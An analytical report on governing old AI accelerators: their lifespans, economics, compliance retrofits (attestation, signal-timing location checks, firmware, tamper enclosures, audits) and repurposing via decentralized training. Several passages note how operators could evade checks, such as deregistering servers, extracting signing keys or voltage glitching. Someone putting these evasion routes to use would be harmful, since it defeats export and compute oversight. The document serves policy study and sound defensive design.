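In September 2024, the record for a single data centre was 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A cluster of that size could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, which is thirty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and three times California's threshold for frontier models. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The same cluster is about 0.2 per cent of an estimated world total of 50 million H100-equivalents. If that total grows 2.5 times a year for two more years, the cluster's share will fall to 0.03 per cent, but it could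 still do a 3 × 10²⁶ run every three months.

By October 2025, NVIDIA had sold enough H100s and H200s for 43 such clusters. Many of these chips belong to cloud companies that would be unlikely to gather them in one place for an illegal project, and a cluster of this size needs fast networking and about 140 megawatts of power. Still, a regulator who wants to prevent such training runs would have to account for nearly all of the exempt stock, because hiding 2 or 3 per cent of the H100s and H200s would be enough for one cluster. Prevention becomes harder as algorithms improve.

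Old chips' share of the world's computing power can also understate their importance to a particular owner or country. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total, implying roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in all. If a country in that position could expand its computing power by only 30 per cent a year, its existing chips would still supply 46 per cent of its total after three years, while their share of the world's computing power would fall much faster.

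Whether governing new chips is enough depends on the government's aim. A rule for new chips could move most AI work, or the work of the leading developers, onto hardware with certain features within about four years of the first compliant sales, provided growth stays fast. But if the aim is to keep anyone from secretly training a model above a fixed size, the main risk would remain for as long as the old chips keep working.

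### How long do the chips last?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not account for retired chips. Sales have grown so fast, it argues, that retirements hardly affect the world total, and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. That argument doesn't apply to an exempt stock, which receives no new chips and can only shrink. How long the problem lasts therefore depends on how long the exempt chips stay in service.

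Epoch AI thinks a typical lifespan of three to six years is likely. The difference between three and six years matters a great deal because most installed chips are young. When installed computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, 60 per cent of it is in chips less than a year old, and 84 per cent is in chips less than two years old. If every chip lasted six years, 84 per cent of the exempt computing power would still be running four years after the rule. With a three-year lifespan, 60 per cent would remain after two years and none after three.

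Meta published some of the best data on failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributed 148 of them to faulty accelerators and 72 to the accelerators' memory. Together, these make about 9 faults per 100 chips a year. At that rate, if every fault destroyed a chip, about 69 per cent of the chips would still work after four years without repairs. Many faults clear after a reset or a replaced part, so permanent losses were probably lower. But these chips were new, and failures may become more common with age.

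Company accounts also show how long firms expect chips to stay useful, because a company spreads the cost of a chip over its expected useful life. A $25,000 H100 costs $8,333 a year over three years, or $4,167 a year over six. In 2025, Microsoft and Alphabet assumed a useful life of six years for their servers, and Meta assumed five and a half. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development.

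The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were depreciating their chips over too long a period, given a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. NVIDIA replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long they use them. Even if Burry is right about the profits, the chips could keep running, because a chip that has lost most of its market value can still train a model.

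Rental markets also suggest that chips have a long working life, though rental prices fall over time. Amazon cut the price of some rented NVIDIA servers by up to 45 per cent in June 2025. That November, CNBC reported that all the A100s at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, were fully booked. When a contract for a batch of its H100s ended, another customer took them at 95 per cent of the original price. CoreWeave has an interest in such reports because it depends on the value of its older chips. But the A100 was first sold in 2020, and full bookings in 2025 would be unlikely if its useful life were only three years. Strong rents also support resale prices, because buyers are paying for the income a used chip can still earn.

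In China, export controls have created a repair trade. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms specialised in fixing A100s and H100s, many of which had entered the country despite the controls. One firm in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 chips a month and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) per chip. That price is easy to justify for an owner whose alternative is buying a new H100 from a smuggler. The repairers told Reuters that failures were rising among chips that had trained models around the clock for years. At 500 a month, the Shenzhen firm could return 6,000 chips to service in a year. The trade could therefore keep many clusters running longer, though it is small compared with China's total of perhaps 2 million H100-equivalents.

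### Do rules on new chips keep old ones running?

Economists have studied a similar problem with cars. Howard Gruenspecht (1982), in *Differentiated Regulation*, examined US emission standards that applied only to new models. Stricter standards made new cars more expensive, which encouraged people to keep their older, more polluting ones. His simulations suggested that tightening the standards could increase some emissions for several years before cleaner cars replaced the old ones. Economists call this the vintage effect, or the Gruenspecht effect.

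Robert Stavins (2006) reviewed the wider evidence in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* and concluded that rules that are stricter for new equipment than for old tend to slow the replacement of old equipment and raise the cost of reducing pollution. In some cases they make pollution worse. One of his main examples was US air pollution law, which set tougher standards for new power stations and for major changes to existing ones.

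The delay does not always do much harm. In *Differential Environmental Regulation*, Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied 44 US electric utilities and found that such rules left them with older equipment, but found no statistically significant effect of the equipment's age on emissions. The evidence that these rules delay replacement is therefore stronger than the evidence that the delay defeats their purpose.

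An owner keeps an old chip as long as its running cost per unit of work is lower than the full cost per unit of a new one, including the purchase price and any cost of compliance. This comparison leaves out the old chip's purchase price, which the owner has already paid, but includes its resale value, which the owner gives up by keeping it.

The calculation in the table uses Epoch AI's figures for chip prices, speed and power. It doubles each chip's rated power to allow for cooling and other site equipment. It also assumes that chips run all year on electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that a new chip costs $37,000 and lasts five years, and that old chips have no resale value.

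| | A100 already owned | H100 already owned | New B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 0.315 | 1 | 2.53 |
| Power use on site | 0.8 kW | 1.4 kW | 2.4 kW |
| Electricity per year | $561 | $981 | $1,682 |
| Purchase cost per year | none | none | $7,400 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent per year | $1,780 | $980 | $3,590 |

On these numbers, the owner keeps both old chips even with no compliance cost. Replacing the A100 would pay off only if electricity cost more than about 21 cents a kilowatt-hour, and replacing the H100 only above about 74 cents. The calculation leaves out the price of new servers and networks, which would favour the old chips further. It also leaves out the cost of staff and building space, which would favour the new chip because it does more work per machine.

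A rule could make the B200 more expensive. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an extra cost of 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, or 20 per cent if the scheme had high-level support. Adding 5 per cent to the purchase price would raise the cost of the new chip's work from $3,590 to $3,740 per H100-equivalent, and adding 20 per cent would raise it to $4,180. Neither increase changes the decision this year, because the owner already planned to keep the old chips.

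The rule can still postpone the replacement. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, and energy efficiency improves at roughly the same rate. If both trends continue, work on new chips should cost about 24 per cent less each year. Starting at $3,590, that cost would fall below the A100's running cost after about two and a half years and the H100's after nearly five. The 5 per cent compliance cost would delay either date by less than two months, and the 20 per cent cost by about six and a half months. Cars improve much more slowly, so a price increase can discourage buyers for much longer.

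The vintage effect becomes much stronger when a rule blocks the replacement. A Chinese company that cannot legally import a B200 has to compare its old H100s with smuggled chips or with domestic ones, which are in short supply, so it may keep the H100s until they can no longer be repaired. The effect could also grow if buyers disliked the required feature. A developer who wanted to avoid monitoring might pay extra for an old chip without it, and the exempt stock could then gradually move to the people whom the rule was meant to monitor. There are no data yet on how large that premium would be.

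### What changes when power is scarce?

Many operators can't add new chips alongside the old ones because their site has no spare electricity. For them, every old chip uses power that could produce more computation in a newer one. One megawatt of site power can run 1,250 A100s (about 390 H100-equivalents), 714 H100s (about 710) or about 417 B200s (about 1,050).

Replacing the A100s with B200s would therefore add about 660 H100-equivalents without raising the electricity bill. The new chips would cost about $3.1 million a year, so the swap pays off if each additional H100-equivalent earns more than $4,680 a year, or 53 cents an hour. For a site full of H100s, the gain is smaller and the threshold is about $1.04 an hour. Epoch AI cites an estimate that complete Blackwell systems, including servers and networking, cost $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, which would raise both thresholds by roughly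 a quarter. Specialist cloud companies rented out H100s for about $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. At those prices, an operator short of power would have good reason to replace even its H100s, and a compliance cost of 5 per cent would make little difference.

Scarce power could thus lead operators to remove old chips from the most crowded data centres years before the chips wear out, but they may still be worth running somewhere with spare electricity. In the table above, an A100 costs only $561 a year to power, so a buyer with a cheap power connection could use it profitably for work that doesn't need a large cluster. Selling the chip abroad may require an export licence, depending on the country, but selling it within the United States does not.

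## Can an installed accelerator be brought into compliance?

If the owner of an old H100 has to prove where it is before selling it abroad in 2028, they can use software that relies on the chip's existing functions, attach hardware to the server, or let inspectors into the building. Software is the cheapest but depends heavily on the owner's cooperation. Added hardware would be harder to cheat, but most of it is still being designed.

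### Software that reports on a chip

Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service that NVIDIA made generally available in May 2026. A small program called an agent runs on each server and sends readings to an NVIDIA cloud service. Fleet Intelligence's everyday purpose is maintenance, such as finding chips that are overheating or idle. NVIDIA introduced it as optional, but now requires some foreign cloud companies to use it. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 accelerators. That is about 1 per cent of the 9.4 million that NVIDIA sold between January 2022 and October 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates.

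According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent records each chip's serial number, firmware version, clock speeds, memory use and errors. Regulators could match the serial numbers against export records. The agent provides weaker evidence of location. The closest thing to a location among the machine details NVIDIA lists is the server's public internet address, which may not match the server's physical location. Operators can also label servers by "compute zone", but they choose the label themselves. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has not explained how audits will verify location.

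Press accounts often give an outdated list of the chips that NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* service supports. TecnoAndroid names Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, as NVIDIA did in May, but the service's release notes show that version 1.4 added the A100, which earlier versions had rejected. The service can monitor more generations than it can attest, since NVIDIA's setup instructions, *RPM Installation*, limit attestation to Blackwell and newer chips.

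| Generation | Example | Fleet Intelligence can monitor it | Fleet Intelligence can attest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

The service can produce an inventory of Ampere and Hopper chips, which made up nearly three-quarters of the chips NVIDIA sold in the period above, but it cannot produce cryptographic proof for them.

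Attestation is stronger evidence than a serial number, which anyone can copy from a label. The agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings daily or on request, and the chip signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to NVIDIA. The agent sends the signed measurements to an NVIDIA server, which passes or fails the chip by comparing them with reference values from when the company built the firmware. A pass shows that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA product running authentic firmware, but not which building it is in, who is renting it or what it is computing.

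An H100 can produce the same kind of proof with other NVIDIA software. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for a single chip as identical on Hopper and Blackwell. Fleet Intelligence does not attest H100s, possibly because it attests chips running outside confidential computing, a mode that protects data and code while the chip is using them. Hopper may allow attestation only in that mode. A regulator could therefore have H100s attested, but not through the service that NVIDIA is now promoting for audits.

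The operator stays in control of reporting. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide to the agent, a single command removes a server's credentials and stops it from reporting. The chip keeps working because the agent only reads data. Since version 1.5, operators have been able to request an inventory report with NVIDIA's digital signature. The signature protects the report from later changes but cannot reveal chips that the operator never enrolled. The inventory can contain errors even if the operator is honest. An earlier update fixed a fault that gave some Blackwell chips duplicate serial numbers.

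### Timing a signal

Timing a chip's reply to a signal gives better evidence of where the chip is. The server that sends the signal, called a landmark, stands at a known site, and the chip signs its reply with its own key. The time taken sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = (round-trip time − shortest possible processing time) × speed of light ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. If nobody knows the shortest possible processing time, the regulator can set it to zero, which makes the limit looser but still valid. The limit has to use the speed of light in air, even though light travels only about two-thirds as fast in optical fibre, because an owner might use a radio link for part of the route.

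| Round-trip time | Maximum distance | Distance if the signal went straight through fibre with no processing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | 400 km |
| 13 milliseconds | 1,950 km | 1,300 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the landmark, so it is not in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. It could still be in Indonesia, because Sumatra is well within that distance.

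The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out. Unless the regulator can safely subtract the time the chip spends producing its signature, each millisecond of it adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance, and even a chip across the street from the landmark could fail.

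Congestion and roundabout cable routes also make a chip seem farther away than it is, so they can make a lawful chip fail but cannot make a distant one pass. A distant chip could pass only if something near the landmark could sign with the chip's key. To reduce the error, the regulator can send a hundred messages and keep only the fastest reply. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip must be inside all the resulting circles.

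The check therefore depends on the key's security, because anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the permitted country while the chip ran elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Still, extracting keys from thousands of chips would be much harder than moving the chips, so the check would make smuggling more expensive. It would not prevent remote access. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Johor, and every reply would correctly place the chip in the permitted area.

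Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the method worked on H100s in a demonstration using servers on Google's cloud. The article gives no accuracy figure, so the demonstration shows that the method can work but not how precisely a regulator could limit a chip's possible location. By December 2025, NVIDIA had privately demonstrated its own version, which times messages to the company's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that NVIDIA expected to start with Blackwell and was looking for ways to support Hopper and Ampere. It is doubtful that the method would work on the A100, because a timed reply proves little if the regulator cannot tell which chip sent it.

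Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. The scheme might also need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, compared with a purchase price of about $25,000 for an H100. The demonstration suggests existing cloud servers could do some of this work for less.

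### Firmware that can refuse to run

New firmware might be able to stop a chip from working, unlike a software agent or a location check. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could make an existing accelerator depend on periodic permission from the manufacturer or a regulator. The chip would stop if permission did not arrive, and auditors could withhold it until they had seen evidence of lawful use.

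NVIDIA's accelerators reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors for tasks such as security and chip management. One of them has access to the whole chip, including its memory controllers. New firmware could use these processors for compliance checks without new parts. The manufacturer would have to help, because a chip with secure boot loads only firmware the manufacturer has signed. Some chips also have rollback protection, which prevents a return to older firmware.

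Rollback protection works only after an owner has installed the update. An owner who expects a restriction can keep the old firmware, and a chip already in service will keep running on it. Regulators could make the update a condition of sale or technical support, which would work best on owners who need either. Physical attacks are also possible. A carefully timed disturbance to a chip's voltage can sometimes make it accept unsigned firmware, though designers have defences against this.

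### Parts added to the server

Most of these methods reveal little about what a chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which are meant to prove facts about a chip's work without revealing the developer's code or model. A small "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator and sign a certificate if the accelerator's work met agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. Adding the processor to existing servers would avoid most of the wait for accelerators with built-in guarantee processors to replace those already installed.

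Power sensors are among the simplest additions and work with any generation of accelerator. One flexHEG prototype already uses detailed power measurements. An owner would find such measurements hard to falsify without altering the equipment, and patterns in them can suggest the type of work, though much less specifically than a record of the computation itself. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Power readings are better at showing scale. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s drawing 140 megawatts would use nearly 3.4 million kilowatt-hours a day.

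A network tap copies the traffic on a cable to a separate device. It doesn't depend on the chip's generation either, and it can help identify a large training run because the chips in one must constantly exchange results. If the servers encrypt that traffic, the tap shows only how much data moved and when. It also misses data that stays inside a server. Storing all the traffic would be impractical because some recent network cards handle 800 gigabits a second, which at full speed adds up to 8.6 million gigabytes per card each day. A working system would have to store samples or short digital fingerprints that an auditor could later compare with the developer's records.

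Replacing a server's network card could give a regulator more information than a tap would. The card sits on the main route between accelerators in different servers, and many modern cards can run their own programs and encrypt data. Some can also read an accelerator's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne regard the card as a strong candidate because of its position and because operators can fit one from another manufacturer. Amazon, for example, plans to use its own network cards in NVIDIA's NVL72 system, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips.

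The management controller, which monitors a server's health and power, might be easier to replace. On some recent servers it is a plug-in module, and changing it has less effect on performance. However, the accelerators' data doesn't pass through it, so an owner might feed it false readings. A monitoring card in a spare expansion slot has a similar problem, because the data it reads from the accelerator's memory may pass through other components first. As of 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocked third-party cards from reading that memory.

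A guarantee processor would need to repeat only part of the accelerator's work. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a processor with about 0.5 per cent of the chip's power could recheck the work of one of them. If it chose the unit at random, the owner couldn't know in advance which calculations would be checked.

### Why an added part is easier to separate from the chip

A part added later communicates with the accelerator over a cable or connector that the owner can reach, so the owner could unplug the part, send it false data, or move the accelerator to an ordinary server. If the regulator relied on special network cards, the owner could put ordinary ones back. If the guarantee processor were on the accelerator's own silicon, the signals between them would never leave the chip, and an attacker would have to alter the chip. The factory would also make the two together, so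 nobody could divert accelerators before someone fitted the part.

A secure enclosure is meant to protect an installed accelerator against tampering, and could surround a single circuit board, a server or a whole rack. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone opened it, which is enough if inspectors will return and the regulator doesn't need to stop misuse immediately. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the accelerator when someone breaks in. One design generates a secret key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall, so damaging the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, so stopping quick attacks would also require sensors that react within milliseconds.

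Companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for small cryptographic processors for decades. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though attackers had broken an older IBM device. An H100 gives off about 700 watts of heat, so the same techniques would need new cooling arrangements.

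Repairs could be a bigger problem than heat for sealed enclosures. Meta's 16,384-chip cluster had about four accelerator faults a day. If a quarter of them required opening an enclosure, the cluster would need a visit from an authorised technician and a new seal about once a day. Enclosing whole racks would take fewer enclosures, but opening one would expose more equipment.

Retrofits of this kind have no established price. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent is tolerable in ordinary circumstances, which would be $250 to $500 for a $25,000 H100. They allow 5 per cent, or $1,250, for meeting regulations. These are targets for designers, and the parts could cost more. A US regulator would also need a clearer mandate than the Chip Security Act provides, because Huizenga's text doesn't direct officials to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

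### Checks on the building

An audit needs nothing from the chip and works on an A100 as well as a B300. The inspector compares the operator's inventory with the chips on site and can keep the visit short by checking a random sample. If a fraction *m* of the listed chips is missing, the probability that a sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is approximately

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

At a site that claims 10,000 chips, an inspector who samples 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent shortfall. For a 10 per cent shortfall, a sample of 29 gives about the same chance. These figures assume that the inspector chooses the chips freely and can recognise a genuine one. Attestation helps with recognition on Hopper and Blackwell, since each sampled chip would have to sign a reply. An inspector would have to examine an A100 more closely.

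An audit shows only which chips were present that day. In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, the smuggler installed 2,400 chips for the inspection and then sent the chips to China. Sampling every rack wouldn't have helped, because all the chips were there when the inspectors came. Cameras and tamper-evident seals can help monitor chips between inspections. Both have long been used to monitor nuclear materials, and data centres usually have cameras already. Some Cold War seals were breakable, but breaking the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed would probably be hard.

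Inspectors also need access. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that the company had been unable to carry out some inspections of shipments involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for possible smuggling. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Before the hearing, Huang had said that the company "counted every one" of its accelerators at Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A complete count is useful evidence about the chips at known sites, but it can't show what happened to an earlier shipment that nobody could inspect.

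A still cheaper option is a company attestation, in which an executive signs a statement that the firm can account for its chips. This gives authorities someone to hold responsible if the statement is false. That may be very useful with a large cloud company that has assets and a reputation to lose, but of little use with a shell company that will disappear after one shipment.

For restricted use, the operator's billing records may be the best evidence already available. Ansari rates cloud providers' records as deployable now. The records show which chips a customer used, for how long and with what networking. Under one proposal, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours to reach at 40 per cent of peak speed, so a warning at half the threshold would come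 at 3.5 million. The method misses chips that a developer owns, and a customer can split the work among several providers unless the providers share records.

### Is chip tracking feasible?

NVIDIA and other companies have called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee objecting to "burdensome" tracking requirements. They asked for a review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. Other critics said the early version of the Chip Security Act gave companies 180 days for work that could take two or three years if it required major changes to chip architecture.

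The bill's supporters replied that it required no such changes. James Petrie, who co-wrote the flexHEG report and is a chip security adviser at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that NVIDIA's own documentation shows the processors already contain the necessary key. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and funds Transformer's publisher, but NVIDIA's attestation documents support his claim for Hopper and Blackwell. NVIDIA has also said that its chips can already gather the telemetry. Since then, it has demonstrated a delay-based check and, in November 2026, promoted Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products" for government audits.

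Those announcements are strong evidence that a rough location check is feasible on a Blackwell chip. It is probably feasible on an H100 too. The companies' stronger objection is that the technology is untested, because a few successful demonstrations don't show how often lawful chips would fail. If one chip in a thousand failed a monthly check by mistake, a scheme with a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms a month, and officials would have to investigate each one or start ignoring them. For A100s, audits are a safer basis for a rule than signal delays, at least until NVIDIA shows that it can support delay-based checks on those chips.

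The companies also object on security grounds. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors, and foreign customers may not want a US company monitoring their data centres. NVIDIA says its accelerators have no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking. Supporters of location checks answer that the checks need none of these. A check gives a maximum distance rather than an exact address and doesn't expose the data on the chip. NVIDIA has also published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, so customers can check what it collects.

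That reply is fairly strong for a simple timing check but weaker for a full monitoring agent. Memory use, power draw and network addresses could reveal how busy a company is and how it organises its systems. Any extra program on a server also gives attackers another target, and NVIDIA's release notes for version 1.2 list several security fixes. Published code doesn't let a foreign government inspect the chip's firmware, which remains proprietary. A regulator could reduce the first two risks by asking only for a signed identity and a timed reply. To address the third, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and letting outsiders compare randomly chosen chips with it, but this would not make the accelerator beside that processor any more open.

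## What can old accelerators do once they are reassigned or networked differently?

A rule that bars a chip from one job usually allows others. An owner who may no longer rent an H100 to a restricted developer can still use it to run a chatbot for a bank or fine-tune a model for a hospital. How much value the chip keeps depends on whether the new job mostly needs arithmetic, memory or fast links to other chips.

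### Matching the work to the chip

In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Fine-tuning adjusts the pre-trained model with a much smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

| Work | Memory | Links between chips | Arithmetic | Suits older chips? |
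|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Very high | Very high | Very high | H100s in large clusters; A100s poorly |
| Fine-tuning | High, or moderate if most of the model stays fixed | Moderate | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Enough for one copy to make attempts; more to update the model | Low for attempts; high for updates | Moderate | Yes, for making attempts |
| Inference | Enough for one copy | Low, if one server holds the model | Low when writing, high when reading long prompts | Yes, including A100s |

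Pre-training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers), because the chips store corrections and running averages as well as the parameter itself. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, before counting intermediate results. Many recent models use mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of the parameters for each token. This saves arithmetic, but NVIDIA points out that the selected parameters often sit on other chips, so tokens have to be sent to those chips and the results collected at every layer. Its GB300 system gives each of its 72 Blackwell chips 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth for this traffic.

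Chips of the H100's generation can still pre-train very large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes tests by a European consortium on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany. The model had 952 billion parameters, with 32.8 billion active for each token. One copy occupied 384 GH200s, which each combine a Hopper accelerator with a central processor. The first attempt processed 90 tokens a second per chip. Software changes raised that to about 1,300, even though each chip had only 25 gigabytes a second of bandwidth to other servers. These speeds come from a test set-up, not a finished model.

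Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 1,300 tokens a second implies about 256 trillion operations a second. This excludes attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. With sequences as long as those on JUPITER, attention could nearly double the total. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 1,060 trillion operations a second per chip for 12,288 GB300s training a 2-trillion-parameter model. NVIDIA reports 1,648 trillion on a smaller model. The newer chip therefore did roughly two to six times as many operations per second, a range that includes the 3.4 ratio between the two generations' TPP ratings.

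A billion training tokens at JUPITER's speed would cost about $430 to $640 at the $2 to $3 an hour that specialist clouds charged for H100s in 2025. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, a GB300 is cheaper for pre-training at any price below about $5 an hour, and perhaps up to $16. The old chips compare much better for an owner who has already paid for them, as in the replacement calculation above.

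Fine-tuning can take thousands of times less compute than pre-training. One common method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In the June 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry speed test, NVIDIA reports that 512 Blackwell chips finished a LoRA test on a 70-billion-parameter model in 0.4 minutes, or about 3.4 chip-hours. A pre-training test on a 405-billion-parameter model took 8,192 chips about seven minutes, or 965 chip-hours. If an H100 is six times slower than the chips in the LoRA test, a server with eight H100s could finish that test in under three hours.

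The A100 comes closest to the H100 on inference. To generate each token, a chip has to read all the active parameters from memory, so the A100's relatively fast memory matters more than its slower arithmetic. At the electricity price in the replacement calculation, A100s doing the same inference work as one H100 use about $920 of electricity a year, slightly less than the H100 does.

This advantage shrinks with the largest models. At one byte per parameter, just holding JUPITER's model would take 12 H100s, more than the eight in a standard server, so the links between servers would slow it down.

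Reinforcement learning combines both kinds of work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that generating the model's attempts at tasks is limited by memory speed and takes more chip time than updating the model. The chips generating attempts can also use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't need fast links to the chips updating it. In INTELLECT-2, a project by the start-up Prime Intellect, more than 800 machines or groups of machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. They used four times as much computing power as the machines that updated it. An operator could use old chips to generate attempts and keep newer ones for updating the model.

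### Training one model at several sites

Ordinary training synchronises every chip after each step. Epoch AI calculates that over links with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years. Low-communication training cuts out most of the exchanges. The best-known method, DiLoCo, comes from Google DeepMind and repeats a short cycle:

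1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for *H* steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones and sends the difference.
4. The system averages the differences, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the new version to every site.

For *M* sites, the average difference is

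Δ = (1 ÷ *M*) × Σ (θ_start − θ_site)

where θ_start is the set of parameters at the start of the cycle and θ_site is a site's set after *H* steps. The update usually includes momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates. Communicating once every *H* steps reduces traffic by a factor of *H*, and sites can reduce it further by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest runs of this kind. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. They trained separately for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. The chips were therefore training about 94.5 per cent of the time.

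*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four US regions, using data centres it already owned. The training system lets each region continue when another is slow or has failed.

| Run | Parameters | Places and chips | Links | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 participants, 112 H100s | Internet | 18% of time lost to exchanges |
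| SparseLoCo test (2025) | 8 billion | 15 participants, 120 H200s | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | 4% lost |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, eight or more B200s each | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | 5.5% lost |
| Google (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2–5 Gb/s | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |

*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a still larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a 1-gigabit-per-second network. But size alone is a poor guide to how well a model performs. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained over the internet, scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing averages 25 per cent. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, slightly ahead of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B at 65.6 per cent, though Meta's model dates from 2023.

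### What the method costs in quality

Training across several sites loses time to exchanges and can also produce a weaker model. The sites' copies drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them can discard some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as the method's central limitation. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the effect grows at the same rate, the factor for three sites would be about 1.24, so 2,000 chips spread over three sites would train a model about as well as 1,600 at one. With 10,000 nodes the factor would be about six.

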